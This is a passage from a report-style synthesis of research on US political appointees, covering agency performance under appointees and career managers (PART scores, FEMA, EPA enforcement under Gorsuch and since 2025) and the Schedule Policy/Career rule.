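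Hollibaugh and Rothenberg find a similar pattern in a longer data series, but the effects are small. An agency that shared the president's views had about 2.9 more Schedule C staff than one that opposed them, and about 0.2 fewer noncareer executives, a difference that would hardly change how a department runs. Agencies whose heads had more management experience also had about two more Schedule C staff, perhaps because good managers can make better use of inexperienced people. The political scientists West and Cheon go further, arguing that most of these junior posts serve agency heads' needs rather than a presidential strategy.

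### Who goes where

Counting appointed jobs does not show whether experts or campaign aides hold them. For *Presidents and Patronage* (2014), Hollibaugh, Horton and Lewis therefore collected the backgrounds of 1,307 appointees from the first six months of Barack Obama's presidency: 370 Senate-confirmed officials, 380 noncareer executives and 557 Schedule C staff.

They began with a formal model in which a president can appoint a professional, appoint a patronage candidate or leave the agency as it is. Professionals always understand the problem they face. Patronage candidates are no more competent than professionals and may be much less so, but they bring the president a political benefit unrelated to policy. The president cares more about some agencies than others, and some posts have more influence over what an agency does. The model predicts that patronage appointees will go to agencies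 that need little expertise, are low on the president's agenda or already share the president's views, and to posts where one person makes little difference.

To test this, they recorded five signs of competence: experience in the same agency, other federal experience, service as an appointee under Clinton or Bush, outside expertise in the subject, and a doctorate. They also recorded two signs of patronage, which were campaign work and having had a most recent job in politics. They treated an agency as being on Obama's agenda if it handled an issue he had raised in his February 2009 address to Congress. They estimated all seven signs together as outcomes because an unmeasured trait of an agency could affect several at once.

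Appointees in agencies on the agenda were 4 to 8 percentage points more likely to have a given sign of competence and 4 to 6 points less likely to have a political background. More conservative agencies, which Obama had more reason to distrust, also got more people with credentials and fewer from politics. When an agency was one standard deviation more conservative, the share of its appointees with a political background was 3 to 5 points lower. Agencies with more professional staff received more appointees who had worked there before or had doctorates, but there was no clear difference in the other three signs of competence. Larger agencies got more people from politics, perhaps because one inexperienced person matters less there.

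These differences are moderate and come from half a year of one presidency, but some evidence suggests that the pattern holds for Republicans too. In a survey taken under George W. Bush, executives in conservative agencies were more likely to think that appointees got their jobs through connections rather than competence. In the same survey, the result for agency size was the opposite, with executives in large agencies generally more likely to report that competence had mattered.

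Kevin Parsneau, whose work Hollibaugh and colleagues discuss, argues that high-priority departments get more appointees chosen for loyalty and fewer with experience in the agency. The disagreement depends partly on how researchers classify campaign work. An economist who advised a candidate on taxes and then joins the Treasury counts as political on one measure and expert on another, and may be the loyal specialist a president wants. Background data cannot show why the White House picked someone, so the Obama results are better evidence of where certain kinds of people went than of the White House's motives.

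### When appointees make an agency harder to control

Lewis argues in a 2009 article that patronage can reduce a president's control over an agency. When appointees take the best jobs, career officials have less reason to stay or build expertise, and an agency that loses expertise becomes harder to direct. Most earlier research had assumed that presidents add appointees to gain control and usually succeed.

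Lewis's main case is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters. It had two to three times as many appointees as other agencies of its size. FEMA was rarely a priority for presidents and carried little prestige in Washington, so it had trouble attracting good appointees. None of its directors between 1979 and 1992 had experience in emergency management, according to Hult's account of Lewis's chapter on the agency. FEMA responded badly to several disasters between 1989 and 1992, including Hurricane Andrew, and this hurt George H. W. Bush's chances of re-election.

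Clinton's FEMA director, James Lee Witt, had worked in emergency management. He cut the number of appointees and gave senior jobs to career officials and others with relevant experience. The number rose again under George W. Bush. Bush's first director, Joseph Allbaugh, had run his 2000 campaign. Allbaugh's successor, Michael Brown, had worked for the International Arabian Horse Association. Brown was in charge when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

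FEMA fits Lewis's argument because presidents had little policy disagreement with it. Its officials already wanted to rescue people from floods, so extra appointees could add little control, while the loss of experience could do great harm. FEMA corresponds to the agency in the illustration above that starts close to the president's position and does technical work, where the best number of additional appointees is zero.

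But appointees were only one of FEMA's problems before Katrina. Most accounts say FEMA responded well to the attacks of September 2001 under Allbaugh. The government then moved it into the new Department of Homeland Security. FEMA lost its direct link to the White House and much of its preparedness staff and budget, and many employees left. Witt, who ran FEMA successfully, was also an appointee and a friend of Clinton's from Arkansas, so appointees do not always make an agency perform worse. The case makes Lewis's mechanism believable but does not show how much of the failure it explains. Estimating that requires comparisons across many programs, such as those using PART scores.

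Presidents may also accept the damage knowingly. In 2004 George W. Bush chose Porter Goss, a member of Congress, to run the CIA, and Goss brought aides with him from Capitol Hill. About 20 senior career managers left. Lewis thinks Bush and his allies in Congress considered control of an unresponsive agency, as they saw it, worth those departures. Some of the damage may also be delayed, because a capable first appointee can improve an agency before its career staff decline under the second or third. And politicians may not see a trade-off. Lewis quotes Lyn Nofziger, a former Reagan aide, as saying that "anyone who supported Reagan is competent."

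### The record since 2025

Donald Trump met both of Lewis's conditions for growth when he returned to office, since he replaced a president of the other party and Republicans controlled Congress. After a year he had 2,571 noncareer executives and Schedule C staff, compared with 1,793 for Joe Biden and 1,533 in his own first term at the same point, according to the Partnership for Public Service. By July 2026 he had 2,928. Adding just half of the government's Senate-confirmed positions would take the total past the 1980 peak, if the two counts are comparable.

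Lewis's two conditions do not fully explain these numbers. In the Partnership's data, which begin in 1985, the number of Schedule C staff before Trump's second term peaked at 1,783 under George H. W. Bush, even though he had succeeded a president of his own party and faced a Democratic Congress.

The increase does not necessarily mean that Trump controls each agency more closely. In *Precedent abandoned*, the Partnership finds appointees in investigative, enforcement and military functions that career officials had long led, but says nobody outside the government can tell what many of them do. The law requires OPM to update its data on individual positions only once a year.

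Vacancies give presidents another reason to rely on posts that need no confirmation. The Senate has become slower to consider nominees, and presidents increasingly nominate late or not at all. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets acting officials temporarily perform the duties of a vacant post. An expert interviewed by FCW (2021) thought Trump had extended his influence in his first term by using this law to choose acting officials himself. Such officials can start work without a Senate vote but have no assurance of staying.

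### Schedule Policy/Career

Trump has also tried to make existing career officials more responsive, without replacing them with appointees. On 5 February 2026, OPM issued the final rule for Schedule Policy/Career, which covers career positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character. About 94 percent of the comments on the proposal had opposed it, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). In the text of the rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), OPM justifies it by citing supervisors who report great difficulty removing employees.

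Officials in these positions lose their right to an independent appeal, and they can be removed for reasons that include "subversion of presidential directives", a phrase quoted in the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026). The White House maintains that agencies will not consider political affiliation when they dismiss someone. But the employing agencies, instead of the separate Office of Special Counsel, will police political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers, according to *OPM Finalizes Schedule Policy/Career Rule to Strengthen Accountability* (2026). An official who believes a dismissal was political must therefore complain to the agency that ordered it.

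Trump's original plan would have covered about 50,000 employees (Bednar 2026, *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*), several times the number in his June 2026 order. The Congressional Research Service explains that the final rule gives the president, rather than OPM, the power to move positions into the schedule, so a later order could add more.

In Lewis's terms, the schedule might bring an agency closer to the president without the immediate loss of expertise that comes with a new appointee, because the same experts stay in their jobs. But it might also discourage employees from giving unwelcome advice or staying long enough to become experts. There is little evidence on which effect is larger. Several US states have adopted similar at-will systems, but Lewis wrote in 2024 that researchers knew very little about the results.

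Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group, and a coalition of unions filed an updated lawsuit against the rule on 4 March 2026, three months before Trump moved anyone into the schedule. A separate case concerns career officials whom the administration fired by directly invoking Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power. In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled that such firings violated civil service law and the separation of powers, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge*. The administration had argued that the civil service law itself usurps presidential power. If higher courts accept that argument, presidents will have much less need for a special schedule to dismiss career officials.

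## Performance scores of programs run by appointees and by career managers

Lewis's theory of appointments assumes that replacing career officials with appointees usually makes an agency perform worse. Testing this requires a performance measure that covers many different programs, some run by appointees and some by career managers. George W. Bush's administration created one. In July 2002 OMB, the president's budget office, introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a set of questionnaires meant to inform decisions about programs' funding and management, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bush Administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART)*. By 2008 OMB had scored nearly every federal program from 0 to 100.

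### How a program got its score

Agency staff answered 25 to 30 questions about each program, most of them yes or no, and gave evidence for each answer. An OMB budget examiner reviewed the answers and could change them. An agency that disagreed could appeal, at first to the examiner's superiors and by 2008 to a special board. Brown's *Guidance for Completing 2008 PARTs* (2008), OMB's instructions for that year, required a "yes" to reflect "a high standard of performance". The questions about results also allowed partial credit.

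The questionnaire had four parts. The last column below gives the average scores of the first 234 programs, from Gilmour and Lewis (2006), *Political Appointees and the Competence of Federal Program Management*.

| Part | A typical question | Weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | Is the program's purpose clear? | 20% | 85 |
| Strategic planning | Does it have specific long-term goals? | 10% | 67 |
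| Program management | Does the agency collect performance data and use them? | 20% | 72 |
| Results | Does the program meet its annual goals? | 50% | 44 |

OMB multiplied the score for each part by its weight and added the four products. For the averages in the table, that gives 17 + 7 + 14 + 22, or 60 points.

OMB then turned the total into a rating. A program with 85 points or more was "effective", one with 70 to 84 "moderately effective", one with 50 to 69 "adequate" and one below 50 "ineffective". A program without acceptable performance measures, or without data on them, was rated "results not demonstrated" whatever its total. More than half of the first 234 programs were rated "ineffective" or "results not demonstrated".

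If OMB did not accept a program's long-term goals, the program lost points for planning and could earn no credit for progress toward those goals in the results part, which counted for half the score. Brown told staff to publish only the ratings, because the scores "could suggest a false degree of precision". Researchers have mostly used the scores because they contain more information than the ratings.

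PART ratings rose quickly. FEDweek's *Program Assessment Rating Tool Recognized for Innovation* reported that 70 percent of programs were rated at least adequate, up from 45 percent three years earlier. Some of this may reflect better management, but agencies had also learned how to answer the questions, and by fiscal year 2008 they had asked OMB to reassess 186 programs, according to the Mercatus Center.

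### Three comparisons

Gilmour and Lewis treated the head of the bureau that ran a program as its manager. They could classify 214 of the first 234 programs. Senate-confirmed appointees headed the bureaus that ran 165 of these, and members of the Senior Executive Service or officials in similar posts headed the bureaus that ran the other 49. The appointees' programs scored 5 to 8 points lower on average in planning, management, results and total score.

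This simple comparison could mislead if appointees tend to run certain kinds of program. Gilmour and Lewis therefore used regression to compare programs of the same type in the same department, controlling for a program's age, which party held the presidency and Congress when it began, and whether the bureau head served a fixed term. The gap in the total score across 186 programs was then 9.7 points, with a likely range of about 4 to 15 points (standard error 2.85). They found no clear difference on purpose and design, where nearly half of the programs had a perfect score.

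Gilmour and Lewis took the status of each post from a directory published in 2000, before Bush took office, so they were comparing kinds of post more than individual managers. They found almost no difference between the scores of programs run by career and noncareer members of the Senior Executive Service. If political appointment by itself hurt performance, programs run by the noncareer executives should have scored lower too. Gilmour and Lewis suggest that these executives may have more federal experience than Senate-confirmed appointees, but they also note that the same job can alternate between career and noncareer managers, which makes the comparison less clear.

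Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, identified the 245 bureau chiefs responsible for 614 programs and collected their biographies. Programs under career chiefs averaged 69.6 points, compared with 63.5 for those under Senate-confirmed chiefs and 58.7 for those under noncareer executives.

After controlling for a program's type, budget and political origins and for several features of its bureau, Lewis found that programs run by appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower than those run by career managers, with a likely range of about 1 to 10. The result was clearest for Senate-confirmed appointees. For noncareer executives, the estimated gap was 2.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Lewis calculated that having a career manager would lift a program from the 5th percentile of scores to the 10th, or from the 90th to the 95th. When he used the ratings instead of the scores and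 included all his controls, he could not detect a difference, so the gap may often be too small to change a program's rating.

*The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis 2012) uses scores for 1,016 programs and biographies of the managers of 977 of them. Career executives managed only 86 of those programs. The study's main innovation was to separate appointees who had worked for Bush's campaign or the national party from other appointees. Programs under career executives averaged 73 points, compared with 69 under appointees who had not worked on the campaign and 55 under those who had.

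Programs run by appointees scored about 5 points lower than those run by career managers (likely range about 1 to 9), after controlling for the program's type and budget, the year OMB graded it, and the agency's structure and political leaning. Programs run by appointees from the campaign or party scored another 9 points lower (likely range 5 to 13), or about 14 points below those run by career managers.

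The estimate for campaign and party appointees is based on only 16 managers, who ran 84 programs. Eight of the 16 came from campaign staff. When Gallo and Lewis compared programs within the same department, the extra gap for these appointees fell to between 4 and 6 points, and they could no longer clearly distinguish it from zero. The departments that took in campaign staff also had other programs with low scores. The gap between appointees in general and career managers did not shrink in this test, so the evidence for it is stronger.

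Gallo and Lewis also used a broader measure that counted any link to the campaign reported in newspapers. Appointees with such a link scored about 8 points lower than other appointees, but only after the researchers excluded programs whose listed manager was a cabinet secretary. That exclusion is reasonable because a secretary rarely runs a program from day to day.

### What career managers have that appointees lack

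Bush's appointees had stronger résumés in some respects. In Lewis's data, 46 percent of Senate-confirmed chiefs had managed in the private or nonprofit sector, compared with 4 percent of career chiefs. Senate-confirmed chiefs were also twice as likely to have worked in another federal department, and they had slightly more education. Career chiefs knew their own bureaus better. Some 71 percent had worked in the bureau before leading it, compared with 25 percent of Senate-confirmed chiefs. Career chiefs had also led their bureaus for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed chiefs.

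Lewis estimated how each of these traits related to the scores. Business experience, work in other departments, and education beyond a bachelor's degree made no clear difference. Chiefs who had worked in the bureau before scored 4 to 6 points higher. Ten more months in the job added 2 to 2.5 points, although the benefit tapered off and disappeared after seven to ten years.

Career chiefs were 46 percentage points more likely to have worked in their bureau, which by these estimates is worth about 2 points on average. They had also served 18 months longer, which is worth another 2 to 4 points, depending on how fast the benefit tapers. Together, these roughly match the gap of 5 to 6 points. But Lewis replaced appointment status with managers' backgrounds in his model, so he did not directly test whether the gap disappears when appointees and career chiefs have the same experience. Both estimates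 also became smaller and less certain when he compared programs within the same department.

Gallo and Lewis's larger study supports only part of this explanation. It again found that programs did better under managers who had served longer, but an extra year added only 0.6 to 0.7 points, about a quarter of the earlier estimate. Previous work in the bureau made no detectable difference. Career managers in the data had served about 15 months longer than most appointees, which would account for less than 1 point of a 5-point gap. Gallo and Lewis suspect that their measures were too crude to isolate useful experience. Tenure is therefore better supported as an explanation than previous work in the bureau, though it may explain only a small part of the gap.

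Programs whose bureau chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher in Lewis's study and 17 points higher in Gilmour and Lewis's. In Gallo and Lewis's data, the advantage was smaller and uncertain. Fixed terms may have helped by letting chiefs plan further ahead, but Congress gives them to unusual agencies, so the higher scores may reflect other differences between agencies.

Turnover could also do harm that doesn't appear in managers' biographies, such as the cynicism among career staff that Heclo described and months-long vacancies in appointee posts. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) treats vacancies as a separate subject. The PART studies cannot distinguish the effects of a vacancy from those of the appointee who eventually fills it.

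In Lewis's study, chiefs with political experience in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 15 points higher on the purpose and design part of the questionnaire, apparently because they were better at describing a program's purpose in a way that OMB would accept. They had no such advantage in the total score.

### Whether PART favored some managers

OMB is part of the president's executive office, and it designed the questions and reviewed the answers. Gilmour and Lewis reply that bias in the scores would distort their comparison only if it was related to who ran the programs. If OMB took 5 points off every program that Democrats had created, for example, the gap between appointees and career managers would stay the same as long as those programs made up the same share of each group's programs. And if the administration inflated any managers' scores, it presumably inflated those of its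 own appointees, in which case the true gap is larger than the one in the data.

The scores show signs of partisan bias, which may well have been related to who ran the programs. In the first two studies, programs that began under Democratic presidents scored 3.5 to 5.5 points lower. In the third, programs in liberal departments such as Labor and Education scored 4 to 8 points lower than those in conservative ones such as Defense and the Treasury. The burden of the process may have differed too. Lavertu, Lewis and Moynihan (2011) examined how ideological differences affected the way officials carried out PART, and Vanderbilt University (2014) reported that career managers in more liberal agencies said in surveys that they found it more burdensome.

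Bush had also added appointees fastest in liberal agencies. If OMB scored those agencies unfairly low, appointees would look worse than they were. This possible bias is a serious problem for a simple comparison of averages, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The gap persisted when Gilmour and Lewis compared programs within departments and when Gallo and Lewis adjusted for each agency's political leaning. Barack Obama's administration dropped PART, so nobody could check whether conservative programs would have scored lower under a Democrat.

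A related worry is that the studies may attribute to appointees harm that comes from conflict between agencies and the president. *Performance in U.S. Federal Agencies, 2002-2022* (2024), which uses new performance measures for 139 agencies, argues that agencies whose goals conflict with the president's can perform worse because they cannot adapt to new priorities and because political leaders choose strategies that hurt performance. Such an agency might have scored poorly under Bush even with a career manager in charge.

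Gallo and Lewis also acknowledge evidence that some programs scored higher because their executives were better at the PART process. A career manager who had dealt with OMB for years would know what an examiner wanted to see in a long-term goal, and that knowledge would raise the results score as well. Writing clear goals is part of good management, but people who depend on a program would probably care more about whether it helps them.

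Many of the career officials who took part in the process doubted its scores. In a 2007–08 survey that Gallo and Lewis used, about 18 percent thought that PART scores generally or almost always reflected real differences among their agency's programs. Another 27 percent thought they sometimes did, 37 percent thought they rarely or never did, and the rest did not know. Gallo and Lewis repeated their analysis with only the 591 programs in agencies where more than half of these officials thought the scores reflected real differences at least sometimes. The gap between appointees and career managers grew slightly, to almost 7 points. This check is useful, but career officials might be readier to trust scores that make career managers look good.

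### Whether the harder programs went to appointees

Nobody assigned managers to programs at random. Appointees ran larger bureaus, and among the programs Lewis studied, those under Senate-confirmed chiefs had average budgets of $2.2 billion, compared with $411 million for those under career chiefs. If the appointees' programs were also harder to manage in ways the controls missed, appointees would score lower even if they managed equally well.

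Gilmour and Lewis argue that the bias could go the other way, because presidents and Congress may prefer to leave difficult work to experts, as at NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. They expected new programs to be harder to run, and found that career managers ran 32 percent of programs less than ten years old and 21 percent of older ones. This is indirect evidence that career managers get harder programs, because a new program may be small and simple.

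The two later studies used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on finding something that affects who manages a program but has no other effect on its score. Gallo and Lewis used the timing of appointments, such as whether a manager took the job right after an election. They found no statistically significant sign that the choice of managers had distorted their main result. But with this method, they estimated that programs run by campaign and party appointees scored 6.8 points lower than those run by other appointees, with a standard error of 14.8. The likely range runs from 36 points lower to 22 points higher, so the test could have missed a large distortion.

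A better test would follow the same program as it passed from a career manager to an appointee. Gallo and Lewis could not do this because their data contained only one assessment of each program. All three studies therefore compare different programs under different managers, and their controls can account for only the differences the researchers thought of and could measure.

Some appointees may have wanted their programs to fail, so low scores could reflect their intentions rather than a lack of skill. A Republican administration, for example, could have appointed someone to run down a social program it disliked. Lewis tested this by removing programs created while Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress, which a Republican appointee would have had the most reason to undermine. If sabotage explained the gap between appointees and career managers, removing these programs should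 have narrowed it, but the gap widened.

### Good scores, good policy and control

PART measured whether a program had clear goals and met them. The questions about purpose and design covered whether the program addressed a real need, but they counted for only a fifth of the score, and the answers varied little between programs. A program could score well by efficiently pursuing a goal that many voters opposed.

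A president might also accept a loss of 5 points in return for more control, as Lewis's theory of appointments predicts. Gilmour and Lewis acknowledge that fewer appointees would mean weaker presidential control and fewer new ideas, so they advise against reckless cuts. Nobody has measured the gain in control on the same scale as the loss in performance, and in 2024 Lewis still listed the best number of appointees as an open question.

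Gallo and Lewis considered whether programs run by appointees scored lower because the appointees were changing the programs' direction, which disrupts work. They think this is unlikely, because introducing change well requires clear goals and a plan to reach them, and both raised a program's PART score. This reasoning is fair for changes that are several years old, but in the first year of a new direction, even a well-planned program may have no results to show toward its new goals.

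Supporters of appointees have long criticized the quality of the evidence against appointees. A Heritage Foundation paper urged Bush to ignore calls for fewer appointees, arguing that they were based on misconceptions and limited data. The PART studies partly address this criticism because they cover hundreds of programs, but they all rely on one administration's scores.

Researchers can separately check agency performance by comparing economic forecasts with what later happened. According to Lewis, a study of state governments found the most accurate revenue forecasts in agencies that combined an appointed director with career staff, or a career director with staff who lacked job protection. Agencies with career officials at every level made less accurate forecasts. At the federal level, agency design made no difference to forecasts for the current year. The PART studies looked only at the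 person in charge, so these findings do not contradict them. The findings do suggest that some political influence may help an agency if career officials balance it.

### Applying the scores to a small research and testing office

The average gap between appointees and career managers is little help in judging AISI, the AI testing institute inside NIST. The head of NIST, a Senate-confirmed appointee under any president, would probably count as the institute's manager under the PART studies' method. AISI would therefore have counted as appointee-run under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, even if everyone who directed its daily work had changed. Gallo and Lewis's full model also explains only about a sixth of the variation in scores, so it could not reliably predict a single office's performance.

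After adjusting for other differences, Lewis found that research and development programs had the highest PART scores of any program type, about 15 to 17 points above grant programs. He suggests that politicians interfere less with research because they find it harder to understand. If so, a political appointee might do less damage to a laboratory than to a grant program, although specialist knowledge is harder to replace. None of the three studies separately estimated the gap between appointees and career managers for research programs, and Lewis advises caution about applying his results to small, little-known programs, for which he often lacked data.

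The finding on tenure is the most useful for such an office. If its leaders change every year, its planning is likely to suffer, whether those leaders are appointees or career scientists. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two estimates differ by a factor of about four.

A testing office would also have trouble showing results. Under PART, OMB asked programs for outcomes that mattered to the public, but accepted substitutes where these were too hard to measure. A tornado warning program could report how many minutes of warning it gave instead of how many lives it saved. An AI testing office could similarly report how many dangerous flaws it found before a system's release, but not how many accidents this prevented. And because OMB scored programs against goals it had agreed on with the agency, an office that switched from testing for one hazard to another could have earned the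 same score before and after the change.

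## What agencies do after new leaders arrive

Researchers can count what an agency produced before and after a new leader arrived to find out whether the leader changed its direction. This works best for regulators, which leave dated records of inspections, lawsuits, fines and permits. The political scientists B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman did the best-known work of this kind between 1988 and 1994, mainly on the change from Jimmy Carter to Ronald Reagan.

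### Separating a new appointee from a trend

Suppose an agency's inspections had been falling for two years before a new director took over. They would probably have kept falling under anyone, but a researcher who compared only the year before with the year after would attribute the whole drop to the director. In a 1988 article, Wood addressed this problem with a method that the statisticians George Box and George Tiao had developed. The researcher first models a monthly count's usual behavior, including its trend, its seasonal pattern and the tendency of one busy month to follow another. The researcher then adds a variable that equals 0 before an event and 1 afterwards, and estimates how far the count moves from the level expected from its past behavior.

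The model can also show how fast a change takes effect. In one common version, each month's shortfall equals a fixed loss plus a fraction of the previous month's shortfall. If the fixed loss is 10 inspections and the fraction is one half, the agency does 10 fewer inspections than expected in the first month, 15 fewer in the second and 17.5 fewer in the third. The shortfall levels off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20. A fraction near zero would mean the full drop came at once, as it might if the director ordered inspectors to stop.

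The method cannot separate the effects of two events that happen in the same month. New presidents bring new appointees, budgets and speeches in quick succession, so researchers need monthly data, and the events have to fall in different months.

In 1991 Wood and Waterman examined seven agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the office that regulates surface mining. All seven changed their output in response to political pressure. Appointments had more effect than budgets, new laws, signals from Congress or reorganizations. Lewis summarizes this line of research as showing that replacing one appointee with another can change the number of lawsuits, enforcement actions, evaluations and certificates an agency produces. In a 1994 book, Wood and Waterman cover eight agencies and try to dispel the belief that the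 federal bureaucracy is unresponsive, according to the bookseller Blackwell's.

Seven out of seven is an impressive result, but all of these agencies were regulators, and Reagan's arrival was an unusually sharp turn in policy. An agency's output can also change without producing the results the president wanted. *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (Golden 2000) cites research by Robert Durant and others who doubted that Reagan's methods had achieved his policy goals.

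### The Environmental Protection Agency under Anne Gorsuch

Evidence from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supports Wood and Waterman's conclusion less clearly. Under Reagan, the agency had about 10,000 employees and carried out more than a dozen major statutes. Reagan wanted to relieve industry of regulation. But according to Golden, his administration passed up the chance to rewrite the Clean Air Act when it came up for renewal in 1982 and relied on controlling the agency instead.

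Anne Gorsuch, whom Reagan chose to run the EPA, believed that environmental rules held back economic growth. She defended cuts to her agency's budget before Congress, so opponents of the cuts lost their most useful potential ally. The agency's operating budget fell from $1.35 billion in Carter's last budget to $1.04 billion two years later, a drop of 23 percent before adjusting for inflation.

Gorsuch and her aides worked hard to control the career staff. They kept lists of people to transfer, demote or fire. They reorganized the enforcement office three times in twelve months, at one point abolishing it and scattering its lawyers and engineers across the agency. One former enforcement official told Golden that at least six months of work was lost in the confusion, and another remembered having nothing to do while the files sat in boxes. Scholars still disagree about whether Gorsuch meant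 to slow enforcement or to manage it better.

The EPA also withdrew 43 enforcement cases it had already referred to the Justice Department, and described the withdrawals as streamlining. GAO's *Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs* (1982) reviewed only whether the procedure was reasonable, because both agencies had discretion over which cases to pursue.

Wood's 1988 article tracks monthly counts of monitoring and enforcement in the EPA's clean air program from 1977 to 1985. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Wood*, activity jumped when Reagan took office, apparently because staff wanted to do as much as they could before the budget cuts came. It stayed high for several months, even as Reagan replaced the heads of the EPA and its air program, and fell only when the smaller budget took effect in October 1981, the start of fiscal year 1982. When Wood combined the same figures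 into yearly totals, the early resistance was no longer visible and the EPA appeared to have complied.

In the clean air program, then, a smaller budget seems to have slowed inspectors when new appointees alone could not. But Gorsuch had helped get the cuts through, and Congress's approval of them gave staff good reason to think it agreed with the president. The counts cannot show whether inspectors slowed down because they had less money or because they no longer expected anyone to back them.

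It is also unclear who was resisting. Golden interviewed 21 senior career officials at the EPA, and nearly all said they had cooperated with Gorsuch's team. The head of the noise pollution office thought the consequences of closing it were tragic, but he closed it when told to and worked to find other jobs for his staff. The one official who argued openly was reassigned repeatedly, each time to a job with less responsibility. These officials had some reason to remember themselves as loyal, but their accounts could still be accurate if the burst of activity in 1981 came from inspectors and lawyers further down the agency.

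The press and Congress eventually forced Gorsuch out, with help from inside the EPA. Hugh Kaufman, a mid-level employee, objected that the agency was not spending its toxic waste cleanup money properly or quickly enough. He leaked documents to the *New York Times*, testified before Congress and appeared on the television program *60 Minutes*. His disclosures led to congressional investigations of Rita Lavelle, the appointee who ran the cleanup program. In December 1982 the House of Representatives cited Gorsuch for contempt because she withheld documents about the program. She resigned in March 1983, and that morning career employees bought all the champagne in a nearby liquor store.

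Clean air enforcement returned to its 1980 level almost immediately and kept rising. Wood thought the increase was larger than pressure from Congress could explain. Other programs recovered more slowly. Reagan had brought back William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, who expected he would need to restrain a staff eager to make up for lost time. In January 1984, ten months after Gorsuch left, he told enforcement officials that their numbers were "terrible", according to EPA Journal's *Discharging Enforcement Responsibilities* (1984). The agency had issued 35 administrative orders under the hazardous waste law in three months, although auditors had found 80 percent of the regulated facilities out of compliance. Staff blamed the states, unclear guidance, turf fights and a shortage of people. Ruckelshaus was not persuaded, but he acknowledged that the EPA might be measuring the wrong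 things.

The staff shortage may have been a better excuse than he thought. Enforcement had lost far more staff than the rest of the agency, and some lawyers who stayed through Gorsuch's tenure told Golden that the strain of those years made them leave later in the decade. A new administrator could reverse Gorsuch's instructions in a day, but replacing experienced litigators would take longer.

Criminal enforcement began to grow under Gorsuch. In October 1982 the EPA hired its first group of experienced criminal investigators, according to *History of the Federal Environmental Crimes Program*. Justice Department lawyers had previously declined nearly 60 percent of the agency's criminal referrals because the investigations were poor. Counting only referrals would therefore have overstated how much criminal enforcement was taking place.

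### Environmental enforcement from 2001 to 2026

Recent figures for the EPA show even larger changes, though nobody has analyzed them as carefully as Wood analyzed the 1980s. The table uses figures from the Environmental Integrity Project's *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026). The group campaigns for stricter enforcement, but it took its lawsuit counts from federal court records and the other figures from the EPA's own database. The lawsuit column covers a full year from inauguration day, while the other two stop at 30 September. Penalties are adjusted for inflation.

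| President and year | Civil lawsuits filed | Administrative cases settled | Administrative penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | 127 | 1,801 | $55.5 million |
| Trump, 2017 | 86 | 1,433 | $45.8 million |
| Biden, 2021 | 67 | 1,218 | $48.7 million |
| Trump, 2025 | 16 | 1,648 | $40.9 million |

Lawsuits were already becoming rarer, and Joe Biden's first year had fewer than Donald Trump's. A straight line through the first three counts would give about 33 for 2025, twice the actual number. Three points are a crude basis for a trend, but the fall to 16 is hard to explain as just a continuation of the earlier decline.

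The EPA's administrative cases have increased by 35 percent since 2021, but they are a misleading measure of enforcement on their own. The EPA handles these cases itself, without going to court, and they usually involve less serious violations. Nearly 40 percent of those in 2025 involved two provisions, one on plans for preventing chemical accidents and the other on drinking water systems. Only half of the settled cases included a penalty, compared with 59 percent under Biden.

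The Environmental Integrity Project attributes the fall in lawsuits partly to new approval rules. In March 2025 the EPA's acting head of enforcement told staff to get advance approval from a political appointee for any action that would unduly burden energy production. This politicizes enforcement by giving an existing appointee more influence over cases, without adding new appointees. But the EPA and the Justice Department also lost experienced staff that year, and yearly lawsuit counts can't show how much of the fall each change caused.

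Counts of work completed in a president's first year can also be misleading, because some of that work began under earlier presidents. Of the 40 lawsuits the government settled in the year after Trump's return to office, 33 had started under earlier administrations.

Averages over longer periods also show both a trend and a sudden change. According to an earlier tally by the Environmental Integrity Project, the EPA referred an average of 278 civil cases a year to the Justice Department under George W. Bush, 211 under Barack Obama and 106 in Trump's first term. Referrals fell by about a quarter under Obama and by about half under Trump, so the president's party alone does not explain the decline.

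Biden's appointees did not quickly reverse the decline. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (2023) found that by fiscal year 2022, inspections were back within their historic range but still only about two-thirds of the 1994–2016 average. Even that figure may overstate the recovery, because the agency had come to rely much more on checks that did not require a visit. It also concluded only about half as many civil cases as the earlier average. The pandemic and the time it takes to build a case explain some of this, but the sharp contrast with the clean air program in 1983 shows that a change of leaders does not guarantee a rebound.

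### Departures and expertise

Personnel records can show losses before they affect output. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) used the records of 3.5 million career employees outside the Defense Department from 1988 to 2011. It compared departures in the first year of a new presidency with departures in other years, controlling for agency, occupation, age, length of service and local unemployment. About 7.7 percent of career members of the Senior Executive Service left in an ordinary year and 9.3 percent in a president's first year, a difference of roughly 110 people out of 7,000.

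Senior executives also left at higher rates when their agency's political leaning conflicted with the president's, mainly in the first three years. An agency was expected to lose 25.9 percent of its senior executives over three years if the president was new, had a conflicting outlook and rarely mentioned the agency's work, compared with 19.8 percent without these conditions. Managers just below the executive level became slightly less likely to leave in the first year, perhaps because the vacancies above them improved their chances of promotion.

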